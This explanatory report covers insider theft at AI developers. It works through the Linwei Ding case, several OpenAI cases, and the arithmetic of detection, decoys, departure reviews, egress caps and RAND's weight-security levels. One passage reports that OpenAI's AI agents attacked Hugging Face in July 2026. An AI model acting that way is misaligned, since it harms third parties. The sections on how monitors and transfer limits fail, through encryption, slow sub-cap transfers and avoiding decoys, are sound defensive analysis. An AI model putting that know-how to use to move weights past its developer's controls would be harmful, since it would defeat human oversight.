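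The tip also depended on how openly Ding promoted himself. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone else. But people in the Beijing auditorium saw him advertise his knowledge of Google's systems, and they could report that without having seen a stolen file. An engineer who had copied the same documents and quietly joined a competitor would have given outsiders much less to report.

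### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. An FBI official called this the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the seven for theft of trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The evidence suggested that Ding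 had begun hoping for money from the government by late 2023, after the copying.

Prosecutors asked for almost six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company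 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The defence argued throughout that the documents were not trade secrets. Ding's lawyer told the jury that much of the technology appeared in Google's published patents, and that one of the documents Google had marked confidential was an image of a cartoon. The jury was not persuaded, but the cartoon points to a practical difficulty, which is that investigators learn very little from an alert about a confidential file if the company labels too much as confidential.

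### Three cases at OpenAI

The other cases are much less well documented, and in two of them it is unclear how the company first learned that something was wrong.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he was a member of a product team and allegedly hid the recorder inside toilet paper. OpenAI personnel found it about two days later, perhaps in a routine sweep or by chance, so the first signal is unknown.

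Unlike a copied file, a recorder may be found by anyone who tidies the room. The two-day lag would still be an underestimate if the engineer had recorded earlier meetings there with another device, and camera footage places him near the room on several dates before the discovery.

The other unclear case comes from a commercial dispute. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) reports on a court filing of 14 October 2026 about a man who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and went back. OpenAI alleges that on 2 June, his last day, he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files concerned at least one unreleased device and included hardware images, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI also claims that he presented its plans to senior people at Apple.

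Apple denies this. It told the court it had found no OpenAI files in the storage areas associated with the man's work, and that the personal phone numbers OpenAI had identified did not match the one he used for work at Apple. No court has decided whether he misappropriated anything.

OpenAI attributes its discovery of the transfers to an internal technical review, but it is unclear what prompted that review. If OpenAI routinely examines what people download before they leave, the discovery may have been a success for internal monitoring. But Apple had sued OpenAI in July over Apple's trade secrets, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to search its records for something to use in reply. Someone may also have told OpenAI about the presentation at Apple before the review, which would make the first signal an external tip. The detection lag was at most 134 days, the time between the alleged transfer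 and the filing.

In the remaining case, The Information's article about OpenAI's model Astra, the first signal was exposure. The lag is unknown because nobody has said publicly when the source first spoke to the reporter. The three dismissals that followed are poor evidence that the inquiry found the leaker, because OpenAI has not called any of the three researchers the source and a leak inquiry can uncover other offences by other people.

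OpenAI was also slow to learn that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. This was not an insider case, because the agents were not employees or contractors, but here too an outsider had the decisive information before the developer did.

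### The cases side by side

Each row of the table below covers one body of material, and its first signal is the information that led the company to the inquiry in which it discovered that loss. The Ding case has two rows because Google discovered the losses through two different channels. Sorting the case by whatever first led Google to investigate Ding would put all of it under monitoring, even though the inquiry that followed the alert missed more than 1,000 files.

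A case's first signal counts as unknown if public accounts do not establish what started the inquiry, even if they identify who found the evidence.

| Case | What the insider took | First signal | Detection lag | Confirming evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, uploads of 2022–23 | More than 1,000 Google files, including secrets about AI chips and data-centre software | External tip from an unidentified sender | About 19 months | Network logs and the contents of his personal accounts | Convicted of trade-secret theft; appeal pending |
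| Ding, upload of December 2023 | 66 Google files, some with information about employees | Internal monitoring | At most 6 days | His own admission in an interview | Google closed the case after he signed a statement |
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | Recordings of confidential meetings, as alleged | Unknown; OpenAI personnel found the device | About 2 days | Camera footage | Charged |
| OpenAI device files, 2026 | More than 100 files about unreleased hardware, as alleged | Unknown; OpenAI cites an internal technical review | At most 134 days | OpenAI's technical review of the transfers | Alleged in a civil filing; Apple denies it |
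| Astra article, 2026 | Information about a model's technique, the accuracy of which OpenAI disputes | Exposure | Unknown | None in public | No known charge; the three dismissed researchers deny being the source |

An external tip, internal monitoring and exposure were each the first signal in one row, and the first signal in the other two rows is unknown. This is far too little data to rank the channels. If tips revealed only a tenth of all such cases, a random sample of three would include exactly one tip about 24% of the time. If tips revealed seven-tenths of them, it would still do so about 19% of the time, so the tally is not enough to tell these two rates apart. The sample is also not random, since two of the three classified rows concern the same man.

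The table is also incomplete. It omits xAI's 2025 suit against its former engineer Xuechen Li and the 2026 charges against engineers accused of sending Google secrets to Iran. Two more cases with the same first signal would put one channel clearly ahead. OpenAI may have three rows because it looks harder for leaks, sues more readily or attracts more reporters, so the count doesn't show that its staff are less trustworthy than those of other developers.

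Comparing the two Ding rows is more informative than the count. The employer, the employee and the kind of destination were the same, and the company had a large security team. Its monitoring detected 66 files within a week but missed more than 1,000 for 19 months. The case shows that monitoring can catch an upload, but one caught upload does not show that the system reliably catches them. Detection depends on how the material looks when it leaves, and what the company then learns depends on how far back someone checks.

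The December alert is public only because of the tip that followed. Without that tip, Ding would probably have flown to Beijing, and Google's files would have contained a minor policy breach, a satisfactory explanation and a signed statement. Other developers may well have closed similar cases. In some, the employee will only have wanted a record of their own work, while others may have been part of a larger theft. The proportion can't be estimated from public cases, because companies normally keep closed cases private.

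None of the five rows involves confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by an insider. Known leaks of weights have happened by other routes, as with Meta's LLaMA, which spread after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. The list is too short and incomplete to show that weights are safer than documents, although their size and the small number of people who need to copy them give some reason to think so. Ding came to light because he advertised what he knew on stage, but someone with a stolen model can run it in private, without needing investors who might email Google.

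## Monitoring staff access and behaviour

Companies monitor what staff do with files and accounts in two main ways, often together. Data loss prevention applies rules to outgoing material, such as a ban on emailing confidential files to personal addresses. Behaviour analytics looks for people whose activity differs from what is normal for them or their colleagues, even if no single action breaks a rule. Either can miss a theft that the logs record in full, because very few staff steal and most of what those few do at work is part of their job.

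### From log entries to an alert

Behaviour analytics begins with a company's event logs, which record the account, time and action when someone logs in, opens a file, plugs in a portable drive or sends an email. There are too many entries for people to read, so *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to process them.

Most systems first condense the entries into features, which are numbers describing what one person did in one period. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) computes features for each person and day, including after-hours activity, files copied, emails to outsiders and the number of recipients. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) divides a longer window, such as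 24 or 96 hours, into short slices and counts each kind of activity in each slice. Most of these counts are zero, because people do nothing on their computers for much of the day and rarely use some functions.

The software then compares the features with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. If an engineer opens 40 internal documents on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15, and opens 130 today, she is (130 − 40) / 15 = 6 standard deviations above her own average, which is extremely unusual. But if her teammates average 70 documents with a standard deviation of 40, she is only 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and she may have just joined their project. Companies use both comparisons because someone who has copied files steadily since their first month looks normal against their own past, and someone whose whole team handles huge numbers of files looks normal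 against their peers.

Some systems use a neural network instead of these averages. Beadles and Cain use an autoencoder, which compresses each window of activity into a short code and then tries to rebuild the window from it. They train it only on windows they take to be normal, so it rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the error serves as a score for how unusual the activity is. If a theft slips into the training data, similar thefts will look more normal.

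Beadles and Cain give separate scores for whether an activity occurred and how much of it there was. Short attacks stood out mainly because an activity occurred at all, while the amount helped reveal longer ones. An engineer who copies a few pages of algorithmic secrets adds almost nothing to the volume of data she moves, but her first use of a portable drive in two years might still stand out.

The company chooses a threshold, and a score above it raises an alert. The alert only determines whose activity an analyst looks at. The analyst reads the surrounding log entries, checks whether the person has changed teams or has a deadline, and may speak to the person or their manager. The analyst can then close the case, widen the search or suspend the account.

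### Rules about what may leave

Data loss prevention software applies set rules, so it needs no baseline of normal behaviour. A typical rule specifies the material to protect, the route it might leave by and the response. For example, a rule might block employees from uploading any file labelled confidential to a personal account. The software can recognise material by its label, by keywords or by a fingerprint, a short code computed from a passage that lets the software identify the same text when someone pastes it elsewhere. A milder rule lets the transfer go ahead but records it or asks the employee for a reason.

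To write such rules, a company needs to know which routes thieves use. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts from the collection at Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre. Insiders used work email in 30% of them, removable media in 30% and remote network access in 28%. These proportions are old, and the removable media used before 2005 were mainly CDs. A more durable finding is that insiders also used another route in 47% of the thefts by email. An analyst who finds one suspicious transfer should therefore check the other routes before closing the case.

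Content rules fail when the material changes form. One of the 50 insiders, a programmer at an investment bank who had already resigned, wrote a script that copied, compressed and merged source code files, then encrypted, renamed and uploaded the result to an outside server. Encryption removes everything a content rule could match, although a rule about the destination might still have stopped the upload. Ding pasted documents into a notes application, with a similar effect. A photograph of a screen doesn't pass through the company's network at all. Limits on the volume of outgoing data don't help either, because a few pages fit under any practical limit.

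Hanley and colleagues chose these cases because the thefts would probably have left technical traces, so the sample can't show how often thieves leave none. Broad rules also overload analysts with alerts about harmless transfers. In its slides, CERT advises companies to tailor their data-loss tools to reduce this.

### Rare thieves and false alerts

Suppose that an AI developer has 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, which makes 1.25 million person-days. Two of the staff are thieves, and each is active on ten days. The monitoring system raises an alert on 30% of the days when a thief is active and on 0.1% of all other person-days. (All these figures are invented.)

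In a year the system produces about 1,250 false alerts (0.1% of nearly 1.25 million days without theft) and 6 true ones (30% of 20 days of theft), so about one alert in 209 is true. The system distinguishes the two kinds of day fairly well, since an alert is 300 times as likely on a day of theft as on any other. Most alerts are still false because other days outnumber days of theft by more than 62,000 to one. People who judge such systems often overlook how often theft occurs, which statisticians call its base rate.

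The same system looks much better when measured by the share of thieves who trigger an alert. A thief has a 0.7 probability of getting through one active day without an alert. If the days are independent, the probability of getting through all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so each thief has about a 97% chance of triggering at least one alert. A vendor could advertise the 97% even though analysts using the product would find that more than 99 in 100 alerts are false alarms.

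Assuming that days are independent overstates the chance of catching a thief. A thief usually repeats a method that works, and software that misses the method one day will probably miss it the next. In the extreme case, the system always detects the methods that 30% of thieves use and never detects the rest. It still detects 30% of active days on average and produces about 6 true alerts a year, but its chance of catching a given thief is 30%, not 97%. Ding's uploads were closer to this extreme, since he hid his files the same way every time. A developer can't tell from its average detection rate where between 30% and 97% its actual chance lies.

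An alert is also useful only if someone examines it properly. The example produces about five alerts a day. If a thorough check takes four hours, checking them all requires two and a half full-time analysts. A developer with one analyst can check two a day, or 40% of them. If it picks them at random, the chance that anyone examines an alert about a given thief falls from 97% to 72%, even if the days are independent. If the analyst then accepts the thief's explanation half the time, the chance of catching the thief is 46%. Faster checks would cover more alerts but would probably miss more of the true ones.

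Raising the threshold reduces the work, but more thieves go undetected. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the rates in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection per active day | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | True share of alerts | Chance that a thief trips at least one, if days are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 50% | 12,500 | 10 | 0.08% | 99.9% |
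| Middle | 0.1% | 30% | 1,250 | 6 | 0.5% | 97% |
| High | 0.01% | 10% | 125 | 2 | 1.6% | 65% |

With the low threshold, analysts receive 50 alerts a day and will probably stop taking them seriously. The high threshold produces only one alert every two days, so they can investigate each with care. A small team may therefore well catch more thieves with the high threshold, despite its lower figure in the last column.

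A company can also reduce the work by waiting until a person has several alerts before investigating. If false alerts were spread randomly among staff, only about 11 innocent people would collect three or more in a year, while each thief would have about a 62% chance of doing so. Roughly one name in ten on the resulting list would be a thief's, compared with one alert in 209. In practice, though, false alerts concentrate on people who work odd hours or move large files as part of their jobs. Waiting for a third alert also gives a thief more days to copy material.

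False alerts also affect staff. In the example, about 22% of innocent staff would trigger at least one in a year. Few would hear about it, but those whom investigators interview may resent it, and staff who feel watched may hesitate to raise concerns. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026), a report on nuclear facilities, lists privacy and fairness among the risks of automating this work.

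### How researchers test detection software

The detection rates in this example are invented partly because good real ones are hard to find. Most published tests use data from Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre in which both the employees and the thefts are simulated. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a widely used release, version 4.2, which covers 1,000 employees over 17 months. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities by 70 of these employees into a record of nearly 33 million activities. Version 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious, and nearly 80 million activities, of which 10,306 are abnormal.

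In version 4.2, 7% of the employees are malicious, 175 times the share in the example above. Software that performs well on such data can still be unusable at a company with two thieves among 5,000 staff. The unit being classified also matters. *Insight-LLM* classifies single activities instead of whole days, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the activities in version 5.2 would mean about 80,000 false alerts. Even if the software recognised every abnormal activity, only 11% of its alerts would be correct.

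The choice of measure can hide this. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is nearly useless here, because software that never raised an alert would be right about more than 99.99% of the person-days in the example. A common alternative, the ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% looks excellent on it however many false alerts result. Beadles and Cain therefore rely mainly on precision, the share of alerts that are true, which they plot against the share of attacks detected.

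In their own test, however, they chose how much weight to give each part of the score by trying many combinations and keeping the one that did best on the test data, so the same weights would probably do worse on new data. They don't present their results as a forecast of performance at a real company, and they say that synthetic data can't replace data from one.

Kausar and colleagues simulated a company with eight malicious insiders and ran the simulation ten times. A monitoring system that combined rules with anomaly detection wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 cases per run. Adding software that guesses people's intentions raised the number to 49.3. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a case cut it to 0.2, but confirmation took longer. An extra day may not matter if an employee is slowly collecting documents, but it could be too long if someone is copying model weights.

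They also found that an email classifier trained on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, did not work on another kind of workplace until they retrained it on that workplace's messages, which were synthetic. A developer that buys a detector should expect to adjust it to its own staff, but will have few or no confirmed thefts to use as examples.

The CERT data are also very different from an AI developer's records. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that they contain no thefts in which an insider gathers data in several stages, and no chat threads, task tickets or discussions of code changes, where much research and engineering now takes place.

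Some studies use more realistic data. *Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database of computer usage activity*, by a team from the contractor SAIC and four universities, used records of real employees, into which a separate team inserted simulated thefts. The false alerts were realistic because the ordinary behaviour was real, but the thefts were limited to what the second team could imagine.

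In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft detection agent and judged 80.1% of them correct. That is far higher than the 0.5% in the example, but the two figures describe different tasks. The agent looks for intrusions and appears to work on incidents that other tools have already flagged, where attacks are far more common than on an ordinary working day. Customers graded only some of the alerts, and the figure doesn't count attacks that the agent missed. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when an intruder's login can look like an unusual but innocent one, whereas an insider uses genuine logins throughout.

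### Thieves with permission

CERT's 2013 study of 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries, by Collins and colleagues, suggests that many real thieves do not behave strangely, which makes the simulated thefts more relevant. The researchers could establish the insider's access rights in 21 cases. In 17 of these, the insider had authorised access to the company's systems. Eleven of those 17 insiders were also allowed to see the material they stole, while the other 6 were not. The 4 insiders without any authorised access bribed other employees, stole passwords or tricked people into helping.

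Anomaly detection therefore loses several of its best signals. An insider with permission doesn't produce failed logins or requests for forbidden folders. Most of the insiders whose hours were known stole only during working hours, so a feature that counts after-hours activity, like the one Kausar and colleagues use, would have revealed few of them.

Nearly all of these insiders tried to hide their activity, which makes detection even harder. Using another person's account splits the activity between two baselines and may direct the alert at an innocent colleague. Deleting files can destroy evidence unless the company keeps a separate copy of its logs.

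That rate of concealment is probably not typical of insider theft. Moore and colleagues' 2011 model covers thefts for both domestic and foreign beneficiaries. They found explicit deception in only 31% of 48 cases, and Hanley and colleagues found clear information about concealment in just 6 of 50. The studies define and record concealment differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, people who take their own work to a new job often feel entitled to it and make little effort to hide what they are doing. A developer worried about espionage should plan for insiders like those in the 2013 study.

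Even these insiders often did things that could set them apart from their colleagues. In 18 of the 23 cases where the researchers could tell, the insider took material from outside their job as well as material related to it, which a comparison with peers might reveal. In at least 14 cases, technical controls should have kept the insider away from some of the information but did not. If a developer removes such access, an insider who wants the material has to ask for it or try to get round the restriction. Both actions leave a more distinctive trace than opening a file.

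### The weeks around a resignation

Companies can improve their chances of detection by looking more closely at people who are about to leave. Under CERT's rule, when someone with access to valuable information resigns, the personnel department tells the security team, which reviews that person's activity over the preceding weeks and keeps monitoring it until their last day. If something looks suspicious, the people responsible for the information help decide what to do, and the company can confront the employee at the exit interview. The company has to keep logs for at least as long as the review period, because some people leave as soon as they resign.

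The rule helps mainly by changing the base rate. Suppose 750 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example leave each year, and the company reviews each leaver's last 40 working days. It then reviews 30,000 person-days instead of 1.25 million. If both thieves are among the leavers and steal only in that period, the same software produces 30 false alerts and 6 true ones, so one alert in six is true instead of one in 209. If neither thief is leaving, the review misses both.

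The timing of past thefts supports the rule. In the 2011 model, 56% of the insiders stole something within a month of leaving. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) measured the time between the last known theft and departure. Of 93 cases in CERT's database, 26 had the right sequence of events and exact enough dates.

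In a curve fitted to the 26 cases, each day counting back from departure has about a 2% chance (p = 0.0205) of being the day of the last theft, if no later day was. The share of last thefts that fall within w days of departure is then 1 − (1 − p)^w. Reviewing the final 60 days would cover about 70% of last thefts, and reviewing the final three weeks would cover slightly more than 30%. Beyond about 130 days, each extra day of review adds little.

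The 2013 paper's claim, in its abstract, that the rule can catch about 70% of thieves is too strong. The 70% is the share whose last theft falls within the reviewed period. An analyst would still have to recognise the theft among the person's other work, and the paper leaves how to do that to later research. The curve also fits the 26 cases poorly, with a statistical test showing a larger difference than chance would readily explain. The paper uses the curve anyway because there were so few cases, and argues that it makes the estimate of the necessary review period more cautious.

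The selection of cases matters more than the curve, because the study included only insiders who stole before leaving and left before their employer discovered the theft. It therefore can't show how many thieves stay. It also covers only cases from US courts, and Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried the rule. Verizon found more recently that reviews at resignation caught numerous breaches, which is better evidence that the rule works in practice, though Verizon gave no rate.

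A departure review can't catch thieves who stay, and it can miss early thefts by those who leave. In the 2011 model, 29% of insiders began stealing more than a month before they left, and the share was 43% in cases where a leader recruited others or an outside interest directed the theft. A review may still catch the last of several thefts, but the company will underestimate its loss unless it searches further back. Even a review covering 130 days would have missed Ding's main uploads.

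The rule also depends on the company knowing who is leaving. Collins and colleagues describe a product engineer at a carmaker who copied design specifications nearly two years before he left and used them to look for work. He accepted a job abroad, stayed for another two months, and copied thousands of documents onto an external drive the night before he left for good. He resigned by letter two weeks after leaving. A review would have found the documents, but by then he was working for the other company.

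Departure reviews can also miss contractors. Hanley and colleagues describe two contract developers who still had remote access after their contracts ended and used it to download source code they claimed to own. A review that stops on the last day would not catch such downloads if the company left the accounts open.

### Decoys

A company can also plant decoy files and credentials that no employee has a reason to use. A decoy file might be labelled as something tempting, such as a plan for the next training run, and placed in a folder that nobody needs for work. A decoy credential is a password or access key that opens nothing but raises an alert when someone tries to use it. Hardly anyone would touch a decoy in the normal course of work, so the software doesn't have to assess whether the action is normal for a particular person on a particular day.

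Decoys cause few false alerts, but some still occur because backup programs and search tools open files automatically, curious employees explore, and an engineer at an AI developer may ask an AI agent to read a whole code repository. The company can ignore alerts from the accounts that run backups, but a thief who gains control of one of those accounts can then read the decoys unnoticed.

Suppose that decoys in the earlier example raise one false alert per 100,000 person-days, and that a thief touches one on 5% of active days. The company then receives about 12 or 13 false alerts a year and one true one, so about 7% are true, compared with 0.5% for the behaviour analytics. One person can investigate all of them thoroughly. But if the days are independent, a thief has only a 40% chance of touching any decoy in ten active days. These rates are invented too, and the real rates depend on how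 convincing the decoys are and where they are placed.

Here again, the days are not really independent, because the chance of touching a decoy depends on which files the thief goes after. Someone who searches other teams' folders may find several. The 18 insiders in the 2013 study who took material from outside their jobs might have done so. An insider who copies only the documents they use every day will probably never open one, however many days they spend stealing. Someone on the security team who knows where the decoys are will probably never open one either, which is a reason to tell very few people.

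Unlike ordinary monitoring, decoy credentials can still reveal a theft after the files have left the company. If a thief passes on a code repository that contains a fake access key, the recipient may try the key months later, and the company will learn from the attempt that somebody outside has its code. A decoy document can contain a hidden link that contacts a company server when someone opens the document. Neither method works if the recipient studies the files on a computer without an internet connection, as a careful intelligence service would.

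To trace leaks to the press, companies sometimes give people slightly different versions of the same document. If a newspaper quotes a phrase that appears in only one version, the company learns whose copy the reporter saw. The company still first learns of the leak from the article, and the altered phrase only narrows the search for a source. Investigators may also suspect the wrong person, because the recipient could have lent that copy to a colleague or left it on a printer.

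## Monitoring the movement of model weights

A developer can monitor the file containing its model weights directly. This is much easier than using behaviour analytics and decoys to cover every kind of file and every employee, because the weights file is so large and so few people need to copy it. When someone does need a copy, for instance because the company is opening a data centre, other staff usually know days ahead, so the company can list legitimate transfers in advance and treat any other transfer as suspicious.

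Research documents have none of these advantages. In a later report, RAND describes algorithmic secrets as spread across code, documentation, conversations and people's expertise.

Watching fewer people also reduces false alerts. In the example of a developer with 5,000 staff, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced about 1,250 false alerts a year. RAND's 2024 report suggested that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Twenty people working 250 days a year add up to 5,000 person-days, so the same rate would produce only five false alerts a year, and analysts could spend days on each. The developer would also have to monitor its systems, because an insider might use someone else's account.

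This monitoring assumes the developer knows where its copies of the weights are. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, though this should become rarer. A company with copies on laptops can't list its legitimate transfers, because it doesn't control where they start.

### Four controls and their alerts

The most basic control is an access log for the weights, which RAND included even in its lowest level of security. RAND recommended keeping the log in a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits, so that insiders can't remove records of their own access. Software can raise an alert when an account outside the permitted group opens the weights file, or when the account of someone who needs only the model's answers reads the whole file. The company can also search its network for copies, and finding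 an unregistered one justifies an inquiry.

Under two-person approval, nobody can open the weights alone. In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee identifies themselves with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to authorise the request. The permission expires automatically. Software can compare the access log with the approvals and raise an alert about any access without a matching approval.

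The second person who must approve a request may notice that the stated reason makes no sense. If they tell the security team, the first signal is a colleague's report, even though a technical control prompted it. This works only if approvers read the requests. Someone who receives 30 a day will probably start approving them out of habit, and even a careful approver can't tell what an employee with a good reason will do afterwards. RAND therefore wanted several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each copy of the full weights.

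Egress metering adds up the bytes that each account or system sends out of the protected network, and software raises an alert or cuts the connection when the total passes a limit. The meter doesn't need to recognise what the bytes contain. Google's data loss prevention software missed Ding's documents after he stripped out the information it relied on, but changing a file's name or labels doesn't change its size. RAND also recommended alerts for sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and jumps in the number of connections.

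A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and network monitoring does not measure the data on it, so developers also need to control storage media. RAND's measures include disabling USB ports for unapproved devices and searching the premises for unauthorised equipment, perhaps monthly. Plugging in an unknown device might trigger an alert. A search is a form of internal review and may find the device only weeks after the copying.

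### How long a transfer takes

The size of the weights limits how quickly they can be moved. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second (10 Gb/s) can move that much data in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes (GB) a day, the same transfer takes 20 days.

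Suppose analysts review outgoing traffic once a day, and each review has a 10% chance of catching a theft that is in progress or has just finished. The 13-minute transfer is reviewed once, so it has a 90% chance of escaping detection. The 20-day transfer is reviewed 20 times, so its chance is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In general, a transfer escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one day's review catches it and n is the number of days it takes (the file size divided by the daily cap, rounded up).

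The cap also makes detection more useful. Without it, the whole file is gone in 13 minutes, before the review could catch the transfer, so only software that blocks traffic within minutes could stop the theft. Under the cap, the analysts have a 52% chance of catching the transfer by the end of the seventh day, when at most 350 GB has left and they can still stop the rest.

These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that the data leaves by a path the developer monitors. A cap on one connection doesn't limit data that leaves over an unmonitored connection or on a drive.

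The calculation also assumes that the days are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for alerts about staff. If the review keeps missing what it missed on the first day, the 20-day transfer escapes detection 90% of the time, like the fast one. The true chance of escaping detection therefore lies between 12% and 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the thief needs all 1 TB and does not compress the file first. RAND advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful. The last column of the table shows that this makes a large difference.

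| Daily cap on outgoing data | Time to move 1 TB | Chance of escaping, if the thief needs the full 1 TB | Chance of escaping, if 100 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 Gb/s connection) | 13 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 500 GB | 2 days | 81% | 90% |
| 50 GB | 20 days | 12% | 81% |
| 5 GB | 200 days | Less than one in a billion | 12% |

The figure of one in a billion is not credible, and it shows how strongly the result depends on the assumption of independence. The table uses the same detection probability in every row, although a slow transfer within the permitted limit may be harder to notice on any one day than a sudden burst. If each daily review had a 2% chance of catching it, a 20-day transfer would escape 67% of the time. A cap therefore helps most when normal traffic is well below it and analysts can explain nearly everything that leaves.

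None of this helps with a research document of 1 megabyte (MB), which is a millionth of the size of the weights and would use one fifty-thousandth of the daily allowance under the 50 GB cap. RAND suggests a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers. At that rate, the 1 TB file would take about 285 years to download, but the document would take two and a half hours. Any threshold low enough to catch the document would also catch ordinary email attachments. For algorithmic secrets, the developer has to rely on content, behaviour or people.

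### RAND's security levels

The 2024 RAND report that made these recommendations has become a common reference for developers. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to resist, and gives examples of the measures each level would require.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist | Measures that bear on moving the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access log; encryption as far as practical |
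| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; uneditable log; controls on stray copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights; approval by several people; insider programme |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on all outgoing data; USB ports removed or sealed |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers |

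RAND's security levels do not address insiders until level 3, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. A developer at level 2 may therefore be well defended against ordinary hackers but have little protection against its own staff. RAND thought level 5 was impossible to achieve in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

At level 3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. RAND offered three alternatives. Researchers can use reviewed software that performs particular operations and returns only the results. They can run their own code on a server that strictly limits the total output, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. Or they can work freely in a room with no network connection, where guards keep out electronic devices. RAND acknowledged that many existing tools, including popular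 software for studying how models work internally, fit none of these alternatives because they give the user full access to the weights.

RAND's examples of output limits are not quite consistent. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 1% a year allows 10 GB. But the report also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, which is 12 GB a year for one person and 600 GB for the 50 accounts it gives as a possible maximum. The monthly quota would stop a lone thief, who would need 83 years to collect the whole file, but it offers much less protection if many accounts are involved, so the developer also needs a limit on the total.

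At level 4, hardware limits everything that leaves the protected system, perhaps to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year. The cap in the earlier example allows that much every day. The stricter limit is hard to combine with a commercial product. An answer of about 700 words takes up roughly 4 KB, so 50 GB a year allows about 34,000 answers a day. A popular chatbot gives far more, so its developer would need many separate protected systems or a looser limit. RAND said setting the right threshold would take more research.

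The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said the weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts this number to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They agreed much more about levels 1 and 2. The levels summarise what these experts believed would work, and RAND did not measure how many thefts each set of controls would catch.

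The insider programme at level 3 includes background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND also wanted staff to know, as a deterrent, that the company monitors their use of the weights, and to learn how to report suspicious behaviour. It cited a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

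At level 4, people with direct access to the weights would go through something like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which assesses people who work with nuclear weapons. The company would also test employees' integrity from time to time. RAND said it was unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, but found some evidence that they deter it.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about egress metering. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its report on these safeguards describes more than 100 new security controls, including a "preliminary" limit on the data that can leave the systems where weights are stored. Anthropic considers this limit more experimental than the other controls. When its systems detect unusual bandwidth use, they can block the traffic.

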